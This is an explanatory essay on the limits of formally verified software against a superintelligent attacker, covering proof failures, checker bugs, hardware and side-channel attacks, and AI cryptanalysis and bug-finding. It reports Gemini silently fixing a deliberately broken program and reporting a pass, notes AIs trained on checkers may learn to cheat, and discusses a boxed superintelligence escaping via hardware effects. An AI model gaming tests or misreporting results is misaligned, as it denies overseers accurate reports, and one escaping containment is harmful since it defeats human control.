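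The most instructive failures were in the specifications. The red team got one aircraft to violate its *geofence*, a software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area, and made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Fisher and colleagues report that the Little Bird's geofence software had a correctness proof and resisted attacks from a malicious mechanic and from a camera module with hostile software already installed. Both accounts can be true, since a geofence can resist some attacks even if its specification doesn't quite match what its designers intended.

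The red team's failure to break in over six weeks is only weak evidence that a cleverer attacker would fail, or even that the same team would fail if given a year. The proof is the reason to expect the isolation between the compartments to hold for longer. The red team mainly tested whether the proof's assumptions were true of a real aircraft.

### Where the bugs were

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in the verified systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of the three keeps copies of the same data on several computers. The rules that keep the computers consistent, known as a protocol, are notoriously hard to get right because machines crash and messages arrive late, twice or never.

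The researchers read the code and specifications and wrote tests for individual components. They also built a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide extra commands inside a single request |
| Tools used to run the verification | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
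| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed after the researchers disabled its protection against repeated requests |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The hidden-command bug was a very common kind of exploitable flaw. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't stop clients from putting line breaks in their text. The proved protocol then carried out commands that nobody had properly issued. The input claim was therefore false of the whole server, even though the conformity claim was true of the verified part.

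One of the 11 is harder to classify. Verdi could crash when a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, because a function ran out of memory for its intermediate steps. A tool had generated that function from verified code. The proof guaranteed that the function's answer would be correct but did not cover how much memory the function would need.

The most striking result is that the researchers found no protocol bugs, since they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. They also examined known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many in the protocols. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that this was the wrong comparison. A fair one would give two teams the same resources, have one use proof and the other use different methods,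 and see whose software was more reliable. That is a good objection to claims about value for money, but it matters less for a superintelligence, which might have resources to spare.

The study covers three research prototypes, but the pattern is the same as CompCert's. In both cases, the bugs were in unverified code, in descriptions of the outside world or in the specification, and the proved parts were free of whole classes of flaw. Fonseca and colleagues also found that the faulty connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

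### What proof costs in human labour

Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those went into general tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. Later papers therefore give different totals, such as about 12 person-years in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) and about 22 in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). By 2014 the proofs and specifications were 480,000 lines long, around 50 for every line of C.

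The team put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. They compared this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high grade without such a proof. (They had given $10,000 in their 2009 paper, which they later called an embarrassing typo.) They estimated that repeating the work on a new kernel would take only six person-years for the proof, or eight including the kernel. That total is about twice the usual effort for a kernel with no special assurance.

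seL4 is tiny by commercial standards. A system of 30 million lines, roughly the scale of Linux, is about 3,450 times as large. If the cost of proof grew in proportion to the code, the human labour would be:

| Rate | Per seL4-sized piece | For 30 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| All proof work, including tools | 20.5 person-years | about 71,000 person-years |
| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 person-years | about 38,000 person-years |
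| Repeating the work with existing tools | 6 person-years | about 21,000 person-years |

At the team's cost per line, that would cost between $4 billion and $11 billion, including writing the code. A large company or government could afford it. Finding the people would be harder, because a 2006 study cited by Fisher and colleagues estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. If all of them worked on it, they would need between four and 14 years.

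Proportional growth is probably too optimistic. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that studies of seL4 found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length of a proof rises with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If the specification grew as fast as the code and the square law still held at that scale, even the lowest rate would give 6 × 3,450², or about 70 million person-years. The same 5,000 experts would need 14,000 years. That figure is too rough to take literally, since it extrapolates from one project by a factor of thousands, but it shows how much the effort depends on the way a system is put together.

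If designers can divide the system into small modules with simple specifications and prove each one separately, the cost stays much closer to the first estimate. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* proposes an operating system built this way, in which seL4 keeps the modules apart. Someone would still have to prove that the modules are secure in combination. Most existing software doesn't divide so neatly, and Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify code that wasn't written with a proof in mind.

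They also advise against verifying everything. On the Little Bird, Linux ran in a compartment whose isolation had been proved, so nothing about Linux itself needed to be proved. The isolation protects the aircraft from the camera software, but it wouldn't protect secrets inside the Linux compartment.

Changes to verified software require further proof work. Small optimisations to seL4 took little effort to re-verify, but one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions used throughout the kernel. Newstrom's complaint about the pace of new features therefore applies to verified software too, but here the team can see which proofs have failed before it releases the change.

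If a complete proof of a large system took millions of person-years, humans couldn't write it, but a superintelligence might, and so might the AI systems that have begun to write such proofs. More labour could also have extended the proofs to the code where Fonseca found most of the bugs, but it wouldn't have moved the geofence to where its designers meant it to be.

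## What can still be attacked when the code has been proved correct?

Even when code has been proved correct, an attacker can still target anything the proof assumes, including the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the chips, the room that houses the machine and the people who run it. A superintelligence could make some of these far safer but could do much less about others.

### Proving the wrong statement

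A proof checker can't determine whether a specification matches what its author meant, and the mismatch can be very small. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, created such a mismatch on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis used Lean, a widely used proof checker, to write a statement that looked like this conjecture but was easy to prove. His proof passed all six of the checks he ran.

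The trick relied on how Lean subtracts natural numbers. They start at 0, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, and 6 − 20 = 0. A condition that the sum of two primes minus the target is 0 seems to require the sum to equal the target, but in Lean the sum only has to be no larger than the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the condition for every even target from 6 upwards. Karazoupis rechecked 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, and the pair was wrong for all of them except 6.

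People also make such errors by accident. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, found one in a verified library for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. The error had been in the formal specification since its first version, in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed it, but the developers had set their tools to accept that part without proof. The project's status page still listed the part as verified.

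AI adds a further risk, because an AI pushed to produce a proof may change what it was asked to prove. Some engineers who work with these tools argue that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. They once asked an early version of Google's Gemini to test a sorting program that they had deliberately broken. Gemini repaired the program without saying so, ran the test and reported a pass.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no general method can remove the risk of mistranslation when an AI turns ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. It proves that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder than the halting problem. It also reports that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written argument, though this doesn't make the Lean theorem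 false. The impossibility result is about all possible texts, so reliable translation of a particular text may still be possible. An author who writes the formal statement first, and keeps it short, has much less to translate.

The best defence is to test the specification. Trying the false Goldbach statement on the number 20 is enough to expose it. It also helps to prove consequences that should follow from the specification, as the seL4 team did when it checked whether its specification enforced confidentiality. A superintelligence could explore those consequences much more thoroughly than any human team and ask the owner about the surprising ones. But it couldn't work out from mathematics what the owner wants, and sometimes the owner hasn't decided.

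### When the checker is wrong

A *soundness bug* lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make every proof the checker accepts untrustworthy, just as a contradiction in the logic would.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that the loop in the ten-tallies program always stops. Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), explains the bug in Lean's kernel, the small component that has to approve every proof. The kernel handles certain complicated definitions by building a simplified version and checking that. Any part of the original that the simplified version didn't use was dropped before the kernel had checked it, and the false proof hid an invalid expression in such a part. The developers wrote a fix within an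 hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

Lean users can also run a proof through an independent checker, and the Collatz proof had passed one called nanoda. Nanoda did inspect the place that the kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let it accept the hidden expression.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, did worse on the Collatz bug because it copied the official kernel's handling of these definitions. Shared flaws like this were also the weakness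 of Bradbury's rings of defence.

A better answer is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean would include con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, so Gödel's limit still applies. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so a false proof would have trouble passing both versions. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to test an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

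Breitner had not seen an AI exploit a checker bug without being asked to, but two specialists have bet $256 on whether somebody will publish, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes a strict checking tool and takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. One expects this to happen because AI systems trained to satisfy a checker tend to learn to cheat. The other also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks experts can examine a suspicious proof in too many ways for a trick to stay hidden for long. For example, anyone who wrote out the hidden Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code immediately got an error message.

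Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for people who read announcements of Lean-checked proofs, argues that Lean code is important evidence, but that somebody must first run certain tests if an AI wrote it. It adds that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically.

The software around the kernel can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug in Lean's text-handling code to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with the usual marks of approval, although the kernel's logic was sound.

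kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more practical test. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a library for ZIP files, and proved that anything under a gigabyte survives compression and decompression unchanged. The blogger stripped out the proofs, so that their presence wouldn't discourage the attacker, and set a Claude agent on the code. After 105 million test runs it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found two other problems.

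One was in Lean's runtime, the ordinary C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. It keeps the total in a 64-bit number, which goes back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gives *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a far larger read into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. It is the same kind of overflow as in the copying routine, one layer below the proved code. The other problem was in the code that reads ZIP headers, which nobody had verified. It accepted whatever size a file stated, ran out of memory and crashed. The compression theorem wouldn't have covered either attack, because an attacker's file needn't come from lean-zip's own compressor.

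A smarter author could nearly eliminate this layer of risk. A checker does one precisely defined job and can be very small, as Necula and Lee's was. The runtime is bigger, but it is also a program, so someone can replace it with a verified one.

### A compiler that plants the flaw

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a way to hide a flaw where no reader of the source code could find it. His 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* gives the steps:

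1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Compile the altered compiler, then delete the changes from its source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one is altered in the same way. A proof about the source code of either program would be valid but would not rule out this attack.

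In 2015 attackers used a simpler method on a large scale, circulating an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. The altered copy added hidden code to the apps of developers who had written nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked out a good defence called *diverse double-compiling*. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick, and compiling the same thing twice always gives the same output, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden trick shows up as a difference unless the second compiler contains the same trick.

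An author can also prove that the machine code matches the source, as the seL4 team did, so that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. This takes a great deal of labour but no knowledge of the attacker, and a superintelligence should be able to do it routinely. It would have to start from some tool it hadn't built, but that tool could be a program of a few hundred bytes, short enough to check by hand.

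### Chips that do more than the manual describes

Even verified machine code runs on a physical processor, and the proof relies on a simplified description of what that processor does. Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a security mailing list message, that formal proofs gave no protection against the Spectre and Meltdown families of attacks, disclosed in 2018, because processors didn't behave as people's models assumed.

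Spectre can defeat a correct length check. Suppose a program reads position *i* of a 16-byte buffer only if *i* is less than 16. Processors save time by predicting the results of such checks and continuing before they finish. An attacker sends many valid positions, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass, and then sends a position far outside the buffer. The processor fetches the secret byte stored there and may then load a part of memory that depends on that byte. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, so by the manual's account the forbidden read never happened. But the memory it loaded stays in a fast store called the cache, and the attacker can work out the secret by measuring which part now loads quickly.

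Rowhammer changes data instead of leaking it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are packed together in rows. A program that reads the same rows often enough in a short time can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which it may have no permission to touch. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien, then at Google, used such flips to corrupt the tables that record which memory each program may use and take over the whole machine. Dullien's later proof about the server with a flipped bit deals with this kind of attacker.

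Chip makers responded to Rowhammer by refreshing the threatened memory rows more often, but researchers then found access patterns that bypassed the protection. A more lasting remedy is to model what the hardware might do, including executing instructions based on wrong predictions, and prove the software safe under that model. A superintelligence could go further by designing a simple processor that never executes instructions speculatively, and proving its logic correct along with the software. Such a processor would be slower, and the proof would still assume that its transistors work as expected.

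### Leaks nobody listed

The timing leak that Newstrom described in 2002 was a side channel that a program's author could have fixed. Other side channels are much harder to foresee. In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered a secret key from a Samsung phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub. Each step of the encryption drew slightly more or less current depending on the key, which made the light flicker. A phone camera takes only about 60 frames a second, but it scans each frame line by line, so the researchers got tens of thousands of measurements a second by filling the picture with the light.

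Programmers can block many such leaks with *constant-time* code, which runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. They can also prove that a program has this property, but the proof covers only the leaks in its model. Constant-time code may still draw different amounts of power for different keys.

A more intelligent author would think of more channels. It might also depend less on thinking of them all, because some defences work without a complete list. Changing a key after every few uses limits what any leak can reveal, and a shielded room with its own power supply blocks many kinds of leak at once. These measures are easier to provide for a data centre than for a phone.

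### Can a proof about transistors hold a superintelligence?

Suppose someone proves that a program never writes to a certain region of memory, and the proof covers all the software, the processor and the layout of every transistor. Could a superintelligence inside the program write there anyway?

Some people who think about the dangers of superintelligence argue that it could attack even software that has been proved correct. It could do so without violating mathematics, by making the transistors do something the proof assumed they never do. Rowhammer does this using only memory reads. They also cite an experiment in which a program made a computer without a radio transmit data on mobile-phone frequencies by timing its memory accesses, although a specially modified phone had to be nearby to receive it. They argue that if human researchers can do this much, nobody should be confident about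 what a far greater mind couldn't do.

An engineer would reply that a designer can prevent the conditions these attacks need. To use Rowhammer, an attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, get code running on the target, keep it running for minutes or days, and avoid crashing the machine. A designer can put the program in read-only memory, refuse to run anything else, and accept only short, authenticated messages at a limited rate. Hardware can continually correct flipped bits. Three computers can also run the same computation, with the system using the majority result. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a particular harmful flip, the chance that at least two have it is about three in a trillion.

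The two sides mostly assume different threat models. A superintelligence inside the computer can already run code and has plenty of time, so the engineer's most important conditions no longer hold. An AI in a software prison is in this position, as are the Sysop's uploaded inhabitants. An outsider who can only send brief messages to an aircraft's controls is in a far weaker position, however intelligent it is.

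Neither argument is conclusive. Rowhammer exploited an effect in one common type of memory, which does not prove that every possible machine has such an effect. The engineer's list comes from known attacks, and the figure for voting depends on independence, which a good attacker would try to destroy. Still, taking away an attacker's control over a machine should hinder unknown attacks too, because an attacker needs some control to aim them.

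Denying control also makes a system less useful. The engineer's opponent gave the example of a system that watches internet traffic for rogue AIs. Such a system can't refuse unfamiliar messages, because its job is to read them. The engineer proposed assuming that the machines reading the traffic might be compromised, and connecting them to the rest of the system through a simple separate device that could send only alerts in a fixed format. An attacker who took over those machines might then cause a false alarm or suppress a real one, but couldn't easily reach the rest of the system.

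### The people with the keys

Somebody usually has the authority to change a system, and an attacker who can't defeat the software may be able to use that person. In 2024 a backdoor turned up in XZ Utils, a free compression library that some versions of Linux loaded alongside OpenSSH, the login program whose holes had alarmed Dai in 2002. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the library, while other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Once trusted, Jia Tan added code that would have let anyone with a secret key get into the affected machines. Proving OpenSSH's source code correct wouldn't have helped, because the backdoor replaced one of OpenSSH's functions as the program started. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

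The usual defence is to divide authority by requiring several independent people to approve a change. Designers can also limit what anyone can approve. A superintelligent author could help by running a system with far fewer human operators and spotting manipulation that people would miss.

Taking away everyone's authority to change the security policy would make a mistake like the misplaced geofence permanent. But as long as someone has that authority, an attacker may persuade them to change the policy for the worse, and the software will carry out the change correctly.

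### Correct code, unproved mathematics

Encryption, which looked like the best evidence that a defender can keep out equally clever attackers, works only if attackers have no faster method than trying every key. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, explains that most cryptography relies on problems that are easy to pose and seem hard to solve, but that practically none of them have been *proved* hard. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be very difficult. If someone found a fast way to do it, attackers could break the encryption in a verified program that relied on this difficulty, even though the program still met its specification.

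AI systems tested several of these assumptions in 2026. In July, Anthropic announced attacks that its model Claude Mythos had found. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) reports that one of them lowered the estimated strength of HAWK-512, a candidate for a new digital-signature standard, from 128 bits to at most 108. An attack would therefore need about a millionth of the computation, though it is still impractical. Another improved on known attacks against a version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The full cipher is unaffected, and Aumasson thought it perhaps more significant that Mythos had found nothing stronger.

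In October OpenAI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. It held that solving the puzzle takes at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. For every such *c*, the new algorithms take fewer steps once *n* is large enough. Many results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the refutations don't make 3-SAT easy, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) explains why they won't speed up computers.

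Refuting the hypothesis doesn't break ordinary ciphers either. An attacker can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem, but the problem needs a variable for nearly every step of the cipher. Suppose it has 30,000 variables, and that an algorithm solves problems with *n* variables in 2 to the power *n*/log₂*n* steps, which is fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Finding the key this way would take about 2²⁰¹⁷ steps, whereas trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁸.

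On 30 November Anthropic published results on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers use lattice problems in systems meant to withstand quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the main result as a quantum algorithm for some lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, the family on which the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based. If *n* is the size of each repeating block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of a constant times log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth.

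The threat depends heavily on the constant. The standards use *n* = 256, and log₂256 is 8, so a constant of 1 would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which would be alarming. According to CIRG, the actual attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards, and attacks needing far fewer operations, though still far too many to be practical, were already known. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the improvement doesn't apply directly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

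Anthropic reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, but expected others to improve the new attack soon. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

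The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and gives no method. It says the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do no harm to the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, warns against concluding that anyone has "cracked" encryption. Without the details, outsiders can't judge how close the findings come to a practical attack.

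The weaknesses are in the mathematics and, according to the statement, have always existed. Any verified program that used the affected methods already had these weaknesses when its proof was finished, and checking the code would not have revealed them.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to solve all of them, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails. One method of keeping messages secret, the *one-time pad*, needs no unproved assumption. The sender flips each bit of the message where the matching bit of a random key is 1. For every possible message of the same length, some key would have produced the same encrypted text, and all keys are equally likely, so even an eavesdropper of unlimited intelligence learns nothing except the length. But the key has to be as long as everything the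 two sides will ever send, they can never reuse any of it, and they have to share it in advance, which is impossible for strangers who meet online.

A superintelligence might do better by proving that some practical cipher has no shortcut. For the kinds of encryption in everyday use, such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question, by showing that some puzzles with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. That question was still open in early December 2026. It may be that every practical cipher has a shortcut, in which case the superintelligence would have to fall back on methods like the one-time pad. Until someone finds a proof, a program that depends on ordinary encryption is safe only from attackers who haven't found a shortcut that its author missed.

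## How close are current AI systems to writing secure software?

AI systems can now find exploitable flaws about as well as the best human specialists, and they can prove some programs correct. Published measurements of the security of the ordinary code they write are much less encouraging, though most cover models from 2025. Researchers measure these abilities separately, and a model good at one may be poor at another.

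### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give access instead to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, other large companies and more than 40 further organisations that maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

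Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the model linked several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, much like the "fatal chain" that Yudkowsky described in 1996. According to Anthropic, the model needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws it found.

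Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the model Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the 62.4% rate also holds for the unchecked reports, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

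Repairs went much more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain each project, only 75 had been patched. In the blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Repairs were slow partly because people had to confirm most reports before Anthropic sent them, and because some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

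Claude's severity ratings also look inflated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares them with the maintainers' ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed the project sceptically since it began.

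Anthropic's published records differ on how many flaws have been fixed. In September its dashboard listed 421 fixes and its ledger listed 202. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, but VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. The ledger therefore probably undercounts the fixes, though even 442 would be only about 1% of the findings. Attackers had exploited two of the 442, but this is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because Anthropic normally withholds the details of a flaw to give people time to fix it.

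### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it as different skills, and found a clear jump only in exploitation.

Epoch measured models' exploitation ability by combining about 15 security benchmarks into one index and comparing each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had found no difference between the two models, partly because they tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

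The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on these simulations. Epoch notes that Mythos Preview completed one of them, which no other model had completed, in three out of ten attempts.

Epoch had no equally good test of finding flaws, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations published each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April, and in May it was 262% above, or 3.6 times as high. But these organisations had also begun to search much harder, and Anthropic paid for much of the searching. Searching 3.6 times as much with an older model might have produced the same increase.

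The free data-transfer program curl offered a better comparison, because its developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities there in May. The developers accepted one, of low severity. According to Garrity, three of the others were false alarms and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Epoch concluded that earlier models had been very good at finding flaws too, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. (The maintainers' ratings suggest that its judgement still had a long way to go.)

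An AI model that can write exploits helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a program has no flaws, because the model may not have been good enough to exploit them.

More capable models have appeared since. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that give a user more control than they should have. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) instead describes that second figure as the number of flaws the model found and patched. If the EconoTimes account is right, the figure measures exploitation and doesn't show how many new flaws the model can find.

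### "Just a bug"

AI-written vulnerability reports sent to open-source projects were usually nonsense in 2025, but by 2026 they probably described real bugs, according to *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) by ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service. ISRG doubts that human researchers would now do better than AI at reducing the vulnerabilities in a program.

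The best public record of this change comes from curl, which runs on many billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 because the project was getting so many worthless ones written by AI. From March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but Stenberg says in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) and a companion post that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. By May, he said, the team was getting more than one report a day (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could recover.

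In October, vulnerability reports to curl reached about ten a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should post all but the most serious reports publicly, so that anyone could help assess them.

On 5 November curl received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for important open-source projects. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

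| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 needed fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities. Whether a bug is exploitable depends on curl's security policy and on what its users realistically do, and a model can't determine either from the code. The maintainers had also recently raised their threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so a few of the other 36 bugs might have qualified a year earlier.

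Assessing reported flaws now costs more than finding them. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (October 2026) cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers assess the findings, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting the cost of any fixes.

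### How secure is the code that AI writes?

A repair is a small piece of new code, and the repairs the scanner suggested varied in quality. Stenberg says a few were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described. Companies have patched their own code faster. Anthropic reports that its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

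Benchmarks from 2025 tested larger pieces of code. BaxBench asked models for 392 web-server programs, checked whether each one worked, and then attacked it with exploits that experts had prepared. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the testers could exploit about half of the programs that worked.

SusVibes, from December 2025, came closer to professional work by giving AI agents 200 requests to add features to real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working solution for 61% of them, but one that was also secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions had a vulnerability. Hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

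The benchmark includes only requests for which a human programmer had originally written vulnerable code, so the human success rate on these tasks was zero by construction. The results therefore show that the agent often made mistakes that people had made, but not that it was worse than human programmers.

In *Lost at C*, an earlier controlled experiment, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assisted group made serious security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than the unassisted group. The students were beginners compared with professionals, and the assistant was primitive by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about expert programmers or current models.

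These results are old for such a fast-moving field. A 2026 model would probably score much higher on BaxBench and SusVibes, but skill at finding flaws doesn't guarantee a higher score. A programmer asked for a feature, whether human or AI, usually aims to make it work. The person who asked will notice if it doesn't work, but may not notice a missing permission check for years.

A developer can partly close this gap by having one model write the code and another attack it before release. At Contrast Security's prices, a scan costs less than 0.02 cents per line. Scanning raises *p*, the defender's chance of finding each flaw, before an attacker has seen the program. It can't guarantee that *n*, the number of flaws, is zero, which would require the model to write a proof.

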